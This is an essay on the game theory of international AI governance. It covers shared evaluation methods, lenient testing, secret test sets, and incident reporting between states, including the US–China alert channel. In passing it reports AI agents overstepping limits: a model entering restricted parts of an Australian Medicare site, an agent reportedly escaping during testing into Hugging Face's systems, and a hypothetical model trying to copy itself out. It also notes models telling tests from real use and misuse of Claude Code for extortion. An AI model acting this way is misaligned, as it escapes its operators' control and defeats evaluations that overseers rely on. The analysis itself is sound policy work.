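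The objection about different uses is strongest against a single agency for all AI. It is weaker against a body that covers only frontier models, because a few companies build these and the same model may be used in a hospital, a bank and an aircraft factory. The objection about rivalry is harder to answer. Chinese and American companies adopted the same agent protocol without a treaty, but they lost nothing by doing so, and their governments might view inspections very differently.

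Aviation's method of enforcement, restricting access to foreign markets, has a further limit for frontier AI because a developer or an army can use a powerful model at home without selling it to anyone. An airline, by contrast, earns nothing from a grounded plane. Mexico's regulator had to meet American standards because Mexican airlines wanted to fly to the United States. If an American or Chinese regulator failed an AI audit, other countries could similarly close their markets to that country's AI products, and the European market is large enough for companies to care.

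## Evaluation methods and safety terms

Governments would have to accept one another's safety tests before they could shut out AI models that failed them. Evaluators give a model a set of tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or answering questions that would help someone make a nerve agent, and score what it does. Two careful teams can give the same model the same tasks and still report different results, because each team decides how to word the instructions, which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets.

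The number of attempts alone can change an evaluation's result. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a test computer each time it tries. A team that allows one attempt will probably see it fail, but a team that allows ten has a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and with 50 attempts the chance is over 99 percent. If one team reports that the model can break in and another reports that it can't, a government reading both cannot tell whether the teams disagree about the model or only tested it differently.

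Governments therefore gain from using the same method, which also saves them work. If ten governments each want results on the same 20 models, they have to run 200 evaluations if they cannot use one another's results, but 20 may be enough if they can. Suppose states A and B have each developed a method, and each would prefer that the other switch.

| | State B uses A's method | State B uses B's method |
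| --- | --- | --- |
| State A uses A's method | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| State A uses B's method | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

If B uses A's method, A gets a 4 by using it too and a 1 by using B's. If B uses B's method, A gets a 3 by adopting it and a 2 by keeping A's. The two equilibria are the cells where the methods match (top left and bottom right), and the states disagree only about which is better. A state that went back to a private method would mostly hurt itself, because it and other governments could not use each other's results, and it would have no reason to hide the change. By Stein's definition, this is a coordination problem with distributional conflict.

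The table omits the benefit of using different tests. If two tests each miss 30 percent of dangerous flaws, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 9 percent, while two governments running the same test still miss 30 percent. This is an argument against relying on the common test alone, since a government can run it to compare results and also run its own tests to find more flaws.

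### What governments have agreed

The main forum for this work is a network of government institutes that Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members meeting in San Diego in December 2025 confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and keeps the part of the work on which the members' interests differ least.

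The network has run three joint tests. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on its academic knowledge, its skill in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

The next test, published in 2025 and led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The teams gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The AI systems that graded the answers also performed better in some languages than in others, and they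 did not always agree with human reviewers.

The third test covered AI agents and looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The teams were more interested in problems of method than in the scores.

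These exercises are good evidence that method matters. They are weaker evidence of how much results differ between countries, because differences between countries in the language test could also come from the languages themselves. It is also unclear how fully the United States took part. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, names nine participants in the third test, all members except the United States, but *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました*, Japan AISI's notice about the second and third tests, counts ten countries.

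After San Diego, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which members agreed, including that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. Members had not settled how much evaluators should reveal, or how strictly everyone should follow one report template. The network finished its first best-practice document around its 2026 meeting in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the document is for outside evaluators. The document covers the choice of tasks, the settings and scoring rules that make results comparable, and ways to draw out a model's full ability. No inspectors or penalties enforce it, and none are needed if the table above is right.

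Standards bodies have moved more slowly but include more countries. A joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission has American and Chinese members. In 2022 it published a voluntary standard that defines basic AI terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also drew on experts nominated by China and many other governments. It reviews the evidence without recommending policies, and sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, categories that officials in different countries can all use.

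### One technology under two names

In September 2026 the United States and China failed to agree on what to call AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi Jinping's visit to Washington presented "super intelligence" as both presidents' choice. Trump said he wanted the new term because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He said Xi "seemed to like" the name, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

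新华网's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the official Chinese list of outcomes, records no such agreement and keeps "人工智能", the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. When reporters asked about the difference, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson politely avoided adopting the American term, saying that China "respects" the U.S. choice (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

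The mismatch seems to have caused almost no trouble. Both texts describe a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. They differ otherwise only in small ways, such as whether the next exchange will happen "by" November (the American text) or "in" November (the Chinese text). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 11 November that he still planned to discuss "super intelligence" with Chinese officials at a summit in Shenzhen. Anyone who knows that the White House means AI can translate the term, much as foreign pilots over China convert metres to feet. Neither government has said what counts as an incident, and that is likely to cause more trouble than the name.

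The name could matter more in a text that imposed a duty. If both governments promised not to build "super intelligence", the promise would cover all AI under the White House's usage, which neither government could intend. Under the older usage it would cover only systems far beyond human ability. A government that wanted to keep building could choose the reading that suited it, and the other would have no agreed definition to cite. The same could happen on a smaller scale with the incident channel if Washington argued that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident". American and Soviet negotiators similarly quarrelled in 1972 over the word "heavy", because the limits on missiles depended on it.

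### When something depends on the score

Test results work in the same way. A government that tests models only to learn about them has little reason to distort the results, but some results have consequences that make manipulation tempting. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Other rules could delay a model's release until it passes a test. Some proposals would use a measure of ability as a legal limit, which would increase the temptation to manipulate that measure.

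Suppose a government values an honest test result at 2 because its hospitals want to use the model. If nothing depends on the score, the government loses 2 by using a lenient test and gains nothing. Now suppose a bad score would delay the release of a model from the country's leading developer, and the government values avoiding that delay at 5. Using a lenient test now gives it a net gain of 3. It can do better by running the honest test in private and publishing only the lenient test's result. If the extra test reduces the gain by 0.5, the net gain is 4.5.

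Other governments can deter this if they are likely enough to find out. If exposure would lower the cheating government's payoff by 9, they need at least a one-in-three chance of catching a government that runs only the lenient test, and at least a one-in-two chance of catching one that runs both. Otherwise, each government has the same reason to be lenient, and the shared test becomes a collaboration problem in which they may all publish scores that nobody believes, though all of them would prefer honest scores.

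Evaluators can easily hide leniency in AI testing. An evaluator who wants a low score for a dangerous ability can word the instructions badly, withhold a useful tool or stop after one attempt, and defend each as a choice of method. For the model with a 10 percent chance of breaking in on each attempt, allowing one attempt instead of 50 cuts the chance of seeing a success from over 99 percent to 10 percent. The network's principles let evaluators measure either a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, depending on the purpose. Both are reasonable for research. But if a legal duty depended on the result and the rules did not specify which to measure, an evaluator could be lenient without breaking the rules.

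European car testing shows how manufacturers can game a shared test. The EU used a single laboratory test for all new cars, and in 2009 it adopted fines for manufacturers whose cars exceeded carbon dioxide limits in that test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars emitted about 9 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 42 percent more in 2015. Carmakers had learned to prepare cars for the test, for instance by using special tyres. Volkswagen also fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected a laboratory test and reduced emissions during it.

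A car that one national authority had approved could be sold across the EU, so a strict authority might lose business to a more relaxed one. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU gave the European Commission power to check cars already on the market and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 a car. The case isn't a perfect parallel, since manufacturers did the cheating and governments mostly failed to check. But every authority was already using the same test, and that didn't stop them from applying it loosely.

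An AI model may behave well enough to pass a test but not behave that way in ordinary use, even if nobody intends this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, which makes a good score less informative.

The obvious way to catch a lenient score is for another government to repeat the test, and how easy that is depends on how the developer releases its model. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so someone would probably discover a lenient score soon. Most of the best Chinese models have been open-weight, while the leading American ones run only on their developers' computers. American officials could therefore check many Chinese results without asking, but Chinese officials would need permission and fairly deep access to check American ones. An agreement to accept each other's scores would have to address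 that imbalance.

### Tests that cannot be published

Some tests are dangerous to share. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires questions about the difficult steps, and those questions are themselves a partial guide. Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and method but may withhold some of the material. According to AISI's summary of its paper, this includes data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, and techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Withholding it is meant to prevent misuse and "data contamination", which happens when a developer trains a model on the test questions and so makes its score meaningless.

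Each state would gain by seeing the other's secret tests while withholding its own, so exchanging them is a prisoner's dilemma even before anyone uses the test results. A promise to use the tests only for evaluation would also be hard to check. The receiving government could pass the questions to its own developers, or learn from a cyber test which weaknesses the other side knew about, and leave few traces. A better-written standard does not solve this enforcement problem.

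Governments can avoid part of this problem by sharing their test methods while keeping the questions secret. They can discuss the topics in the network's best-practice document, such as settings, scoring and record-keeping, without revealing anything sensitive. Two governments could also run their secret tests on the same ten public models and compare only the scores. If both tests rank the models in the same order, they are probably measuring something similar. This check is limited because two tests that agree about older models may disagree about a much stronger one, and governments will care most about the strongest models.

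### Whose method becomes the standard

Even governments that would never cheat may want different tests. The American member of the network is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). After the San Diego meeting, NIST (2026) wrote that the preliminary consensus reflected many of the center's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests. It also said that the center would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A country whose method becomes the common one does not have to retrain its evaluators, and its earlier results remain comparable with everyone's new ones. In the first table, this advantage is the difference between the 4 and the 3.

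An evaluation method can also favour one country's models. A test written only in English will probably overrate a model trained mostly on English text, which is one reason for the network's principle that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. Such a test is unfair even if nobody cheats, so inspectors would not make it fairer. The governments need to bargain over what the test covers, and could perhaps include tasks from each side.

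The United States and China may have nothing to bargain over on some subjects, such as political content. When the American center tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it counted how often they repeated what it called inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. China's technical standard for generative AI has developers test their models with at least 2,000 questions, some of them meant to catch answers that violate "core socialist values". An answer about Taiwan that passes one of these tests could well fail the other. Each government would rather keep its own test than adopt the other's, so this is not a coordination problem, and the two would do best to leave political content out of an agreement.

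The incentive to adopt a single method is also weaker than it was for railways, because a developer that sells in two markets can take two tests, whereas a train cannot run on the wrong gauge. Taking both tests costs money and delays releases, but may not be a great burden for a company that spends billions on training. Rival American and Chinese methods could therefore last a long time. The main loss would be that neither government could easily interpret the other's results, which matters most when they are trying to find out whether a particular model is dangerous.

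Bessent hopes to exchange norms for testing large models with China, according to a Chinese news site's report of his November speech (凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜*, 2026). Exchanging published methods for, say, testing whether an agent leaks private data should be easy, since each side could use what it learned regardless of what the other did. Sharing tests for biological weapons would require much more trust. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, doesn't want an international body to be able to impose consequences based on test results. He warns against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). If no international duty depends on the scores, neither government has much reason to deceive the other with false ones, but neither can use them to hold back the other's model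 if it fails.

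## Reporting AI incidents across borders

Tests will miss some dangerous behaviour, so governments also want to know when a model has already done something it should not have. On 18 June 2026, during an internal OpenAI exercise, one of the company's models got into restricted parts of a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, twelve weeks later. The model had reached non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen any patient's records. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had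 taken too long. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays within the Australian government as well.

For a warning to cross a border in time, both sides must agree on what counts as an incident, someone must decide to report it, and someone on the other side must act. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body that would treat definitions, routine information sharing, notification procedures and post-incident reviews as separate jobs. The separation is useful because the four questions for sorting a rule have different answers for different jobs.

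| | Common definitions, severity scales and forms | The decision to report | An alert about an emergency that could spread or look like an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If all others comply, does a state gain by deviating? | No | Yes, it avoids blame and keeps its secrets | Usually not |
| Would it hide the deviation? | No | Yes | Perhaps, while it hoped to contain the problem |
| Are there several acceptable outcomes that states rank differently? | Yes, each prefers its own definitions | Yes, over how much detail to give | Yes, but the differences are small |
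| Does complying get cheaper as others comply? | Yes | A little, if reports become routine and attract less blame | Yes, since a line is useful only if someone answers it |

The left column describes a coordination problem, the middle one a collaboration problem, and the right one something close to a common aversion.

### A common form

The OECD has already written a common form. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) lists 29 items that a report could include, such as when the incident happened, who suffered harm and what the AI system was meant to do. Seven of the items are mandatory for anyone who uses the form, but no country has to use it. A government that invented its own form would mainly make its reports harder to compare with everyone else's.

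Nuclear safety shows what a common scale for reporting incidents can and cannot do. In 1990, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced a scale that rates nuclear events from 1 to 7. Many countries adopted it without the threat of penalties, because a single number helps any government explain an accident to its public. But the country where an accident happens rates it. Japanese officials first rated the March 2011 Fukushima disaster 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the earthquake. Their measurements were incomplete, so the changes do not prove bad faith. But a government that wanted to play down an accident could also have chosen a low rating, and a better scale would not have prevented that.

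### Why a state might keep quiet

A developer that reports an incident may lose customers, face lawsuits and reveal how its systems work. Its government may also be embarrassed, and may not want a rival to learn how capable the model is. Reporting mostly benefits others, who can look for the same fault in their own systems.

Suppose each of two states has one AI incident a year. A state that reports its incident loses 3 units of value, and the other state gets a warning worth 5 units.

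| | State B reports | State B conceals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State A reports | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| State A conceals | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a state loses 3 by reporting an AI incident, and every other state gains 5 from the report. With two states, each is better off by 3 if it conceals, whatever the other does, so both conceal and get 0, when each could have had 2 if both had reported. The waste grows with membership. Among 20 states, one report would be worth 95 in total to the other 19, but the state with the incident would still be better off by 3 if it concealed it.

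The table helps explain why companies might ask for rules that bind them. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, spoke to the UN Security Council. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a global alert system and Altman for fast, shared incident reporting. A company that would lose by reporting alone may still gain if its competitors have to report too. Large companies can also handle the paperwork more easily than small ones, so their support does not prove that the rule would be good for everyone.

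A state's incentive to report an incident depends on how much it would lose by reporting and how likely concealment is to be exposed. Suppose a state loses 10 units if its concealment is exposed. If it loses 3 by reporting, it does better to report when the chance of exposure is above 30 percent. If confidentiality cuts the loss from reporting to 1, the chance only has to be above 10 percent. If other states punish the reporter and that loss rises to 8, the chance has to be above 80 percent. Practices in aviation, nuclear power and public health have each changed these quantities, sometimes in ways that discourage reporting.

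### Aviation: removing the blame

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a scheme for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports, from which it removes the names. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional breach if the pilot reported it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident. Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers, most of whom would have had little to gain by writing to the regulator, now send in roughly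 100,000 reports a year.

The international rules for aircraft accidents follow a similar idea. The state where an aircraft crashes must notify the states where it was registered, operated, designed and built, and they may take part in the investigation. The investigation's stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. States generally comply with the duty to notify, since nobody can hide an airliner crash for long, but they are worse at producing the final report. IATA, the airlines' trade association, complained in 2023 that only 96 of 214 accident investigations over five years had met the international requirements. Writing a thorough report takes money and expertise, and some governments would rather not publish an account of their own failures.

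AI incidents often resemble the United crew's near miss more than the TWA crash. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's model entered the Medicare site, and the people best placed to know about it worked for the developer. Aviation's treatment of near misses is therefore the more useful precedent. But pilots who report a confusing instruction protect themselves as well as others, since they will fly the same approach again, while a developer that has fixed its own model gains much less by telling its competitors how.

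### Nuclear accidents: harm that others can measure

The Soviet Union kept quiet after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers' contaminated shoes set off radiation alarms at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Moscow announced the accident that evening. By the end of October, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and brought it into force. It obliges a state to tell others at once about an accident whose radiation may cross a border and affect their safety, and to give its time, place and nature. States may choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

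In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106 at levels too low to endanger people there. No state reported a release. Masson and colleagues (2019, *PNAS*) traced the cloud to the southern Urals and thought the most likely source was a Russian reprocessing plant at Mayak. Russia denied any accident at the plant. One probable failure is weak evidence of how often states comply, because releases large enough to trigger the duty to report are rare. It does show that a state may stay silent even when its neighbours can measure the evidence, if it expects no penalty beyond their suspicion.

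An AI incident might leave no such evidence. If a model tried and failed to copy itself out of a developer's computers, the only records would be on those computers. Governments could make exposure more likely by protecting employees who speak out and by sending in auditors, which would partly substitute for the Swedish alarms.

### Epidemics: punishing the reporter

Under the International Health Regulations, a state must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The current version, in force since 2007, also lets the WHO act on reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to confirm them. The government must give a first reply within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020, the WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, which turned out to be the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It received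 an answer on 3 January.

South Africa was much faster to report a new variant of the same virus, later named Omicron. Its scientists announced the variant in November 2021, soon after identifying it, and within days dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African government complained that these countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants. The regulations require a state that severely restricts travel to explain its reasons to the WHO, but the WHO cannot make it lift the restrictions.

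South Africa reported the variant anyway, so the prospect of heavy losses does not always deter reporting. Its scientists had their own reasons for publishing, and other laboratories would soon have found the variant. A government with weaker laboratories and a larger tourist trade might decide to wait a week. Governments would create the same temptation to delay if they closed their markets to a country's AI products after every honest report. Albanese had good grounds to criticise a twelve-week delay, but if governments were as harsh about prompt reports as about late ones, other developers would have less reason to report promptly.

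### What AI laws require

Several laws now require frontier developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. It will also require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

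The audits may matter more than the deadlines. The New York law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A fine that small would do little to make a developer report an incident if it feared losing a large contract. The developer might worry more that an auditor would find the incident in its records, or that an employee would report it under the whistleblower protections in California's law.

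In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents, wherever they are based. They report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The law requires reports "without undue delay", but a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, which gives developers a much stronger reason to comply than New York's fines do.

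A company in San Francisco may have to report an incident to the AI Office in Brussels, but none of these laws requires a government that receives a report to share it with another government. The EU's act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, but doesn't require it to. China's cybersecurity rules require network operators to report serious incidents within hours, but those reports go to Chinese authorities.

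The definitions also leave gaps. California's law counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified on that ground. Even if it had, the report would have gone to officials in California, and Australia would still have depended on OpenAI choosing to tell it.

### When an accident looks like an attack

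A state can do worse by staying silent about an accident than by explaining it if the other side might mistake the accident for an attack. Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing breaks into the control system of a Chinese port. If Washington explains, it takes the usual loss of 3. If it says nothing, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Beijing treats the break-in as an American operation and retaliates, causing the United States a loss of 40. The expected loss from silence is then 8, so Washington does better to explain, whatever Beijing does about its own incidents.

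A state that wants to report an AI incident needs no penalty to make it do so, but it does need to know whom to call, and the other side has to recognise the message. States can settle these matters by convention. The United States and the Soviet Union settled some of them in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. A convention works only if the message reaches the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crew, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the case he could use to order a nuclear strike.

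Trust is still a problem, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call the hotline and claim the attack was an accident. The government receiving the call will want evidence, such as records of what the AI agent did, but those records may expose the developer's methods. A hotline therefore works best when the evidence is easy to share or the two governments already partly trust each other.

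An accident of roughly this kind has already happened between companies. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre on international security in Beijing, cites the incident as a reason for Washington and Beijing to keep talking. Roytburg reports that when Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, and his team tried to defend the company with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, and the team turned to an open Chinese model. A victim under attack needs practical help quickly, which a report that reaches only a regulator will not provide.

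### The channel between Washington and Beijing

At the Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to an incident channel, which is the two governments' only arrangement made specifically for AI incidents. According to Stan, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. In November, Bessent described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, part of a dialogue meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, which uses "superintelligence" in the White House's broad sense, adds that the alerts would concern each country's own models.

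This wording leaves out most of what an official on duty would need to know. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* notes that public statements do not name the staff or describe what should follow an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Nobody has said publicly which channel would be used to report an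 accident with a military AI system.

Bessent gave no start date for the channel in his November speech. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the September result only as an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. Neither government had announced an alert through the channel by early December, and it may not be working yet.

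Earlier communication lines between the United States and China give some reason for caution. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts that Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take Bill Clinton's call after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. In 2016, a Chinese ship acknowledged radio requests to return an American underwater drone and then ignored them. Equipment failure did not cause these silences. A government may choose not to respond because it wants to show anger or has not yet decided what to say, so it is unsafe to assume that both sides want the call to go through.

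Some delay is bureaucratic. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' approval produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. Godek and Elmgren would build on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the U.S. and Chinese militaries regularly discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. They would also include technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists, who would then at least know one another before an emergency. logogram, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, considers a light but formal notification mechanism relatively achievable.

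The emergency line and the definitions seem to be coordination problems, but routine reporting is less clearly one. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and accusations of AI theft as obstacles, and a report on how a model escaped its controls could give a rival useful technical information. The US and China could start by requiring alerts only for incidents that have already affected the other country's systems. The other side could often see those for itself, so hiding them would gain little.

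### Who hears first

A model's discovery can call for a warning even when nothing has gone wrong. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says the companies told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and saw no immediate threat to the public. Newer American encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected.

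Others learned of the discovery in stages. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. US officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Most other governments probably learned of it from the public statement.

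The companies had a good reason to withhold some details. An incident report usually helps readers avoid the same accident, whereas the details of a broken cipher would help them attack anyone who had not yet replaced it. But American agencies heard before other governments, so for a time they knew more about how to read protected messages. If that knowledge is worth 6 to a state, the benefit of concealment in the earlier example rises from 3 to 9, and reporting is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above 90 percent.

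Whether the US-China channel covers such a case is unclear, since no model misbehaved and no system suffered damage. Nothing public indicates that Washington used it to tell Beijing about the attack. But the advice to change to the newer standards was public, and Chinese banks could follow it, or move to quantum-resistant standards of their own, without knowing how the attack worked. A duty to pass on such protective advice within a few days would be much easier to accept than a duty to share the methods. It would still hinder intelligence agencies, because every foreign network that took the advice would be harder to spy on.

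## Preventing misuse by non-state groups

A flaw in widely used encryption is as useful to a criminal gang as to an intelligence agency, and even governments that spy on each other have banks and hospitals to protect from criminals. AI could also help such groups in other ways. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little training make biological weapons. That August, Anthropic reported that one hacker had used its Claude Code agent to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services.

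Many proposals for AI cooperation between rivals start from these dangers. The argument is that no state wants terrorists to have a biological weapon, so each has its own reason to keep AI from helping them and would gain nothing by cheating on an agreement to do so. Roytburg reports that Amodei told the Security Council to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* urged Washington to seek common ground with China on the same danger and on cyberattacks. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that AI-aided terrorism could endanger both countries, but thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon.

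The argument depends on every state disliking these attacks, being likely to suffer from them, and finding its own precautions worth taking. It also depends on states being able to guard against terrorists together without helping a rival in other ways. Every state probably does dislike attacks with weapons that could start a pandemic. Several governments have armed terrorist groups with guns and explosives, but none is known to have given one a nuclear or biological weapon. Governments' attitudes to crime vary much more.

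### The weakest link

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds a section of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so the least careful owner determines how safe everyone is. Some controls on terrorism work this way. If a group needs one dangerous ingredient and can buy it in even one country, strict rules in the other countries will not stop the group.

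Suppose two states can each have strict or lax controls on such an ingredient. Strict controls lower a state's payoff by 2, and being safe from an attack raises it by 5. The states are safe only if both have strict controls.

| | State B is strict | State B is lax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State A is strict | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
| State A is lax | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict and 0 by being lax. If B is lax, A loses 2 by being strict and nothing by being lax. The game has two equilibria, one in which both states are strict and one in which both are lax, and both states prefer the first. This is an assurance game, in which mistrust is the only obstacle to both being strict. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would gain by relaxing its controls while B kept its own, but here both states would lose protection.

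A should be strict if it thinks the chance that B will be strict is above 40 percent, because at that point the expected benefit (0.4 × 5) equals the cost of 2. Trust becomes much harder with more states. If there are 20, and each of the other 19 has a 95 percent chance of being strict, there is only a 38 percent chance that all of them will be (0.95¹⁹). A would then do better to save its money, even though no state wants an attack and nearly all are reliable. In Snidal's coordination game, extra members need not make agreement harder, but here each extra member is another state that might not be strict.

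### When costs are high or the harm falls elsewhere

Now suppose B is a poor country with few trained inspectors, so strict controls would cost it 6. That is 1 more than the protection is worth to B, so it would rather stay lax. A would still gain 3 if both were strict, so it could afford to cover B's shortfall. But if A paid 2 in advance, B would end up with 1 if it tightened its controls and 2 if it kept the money and stayed lax. A therefore has to pay in stages as B's controls improve, or supply equipment and training instead of cash, and it needs a way to check the results.

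A state may also be lax because it expects misuse to do it little harm. If B values protection at only 1, controls that cost 2 are not worthwhile for it, even though that cost is low.

A prisoner's dilemma arises when each state's efforts add to the total protection, rather than protection depending on the worst performer. For example, when gangs use AI-generated voices to cheat people in several countries, each gang that the police break up reduces the losses a little, whatever happens to the others. If each state's policing saves each of two states 3 and costs the state that does it 4, a state that polices alone loses 1, while its neighbour gains 3 without spending anything.

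| How protection works | Both act | State acts alone | State leaves it to the other | Neither acts | Result for a state like this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest link, protection worth 5, cost 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Assurance game |
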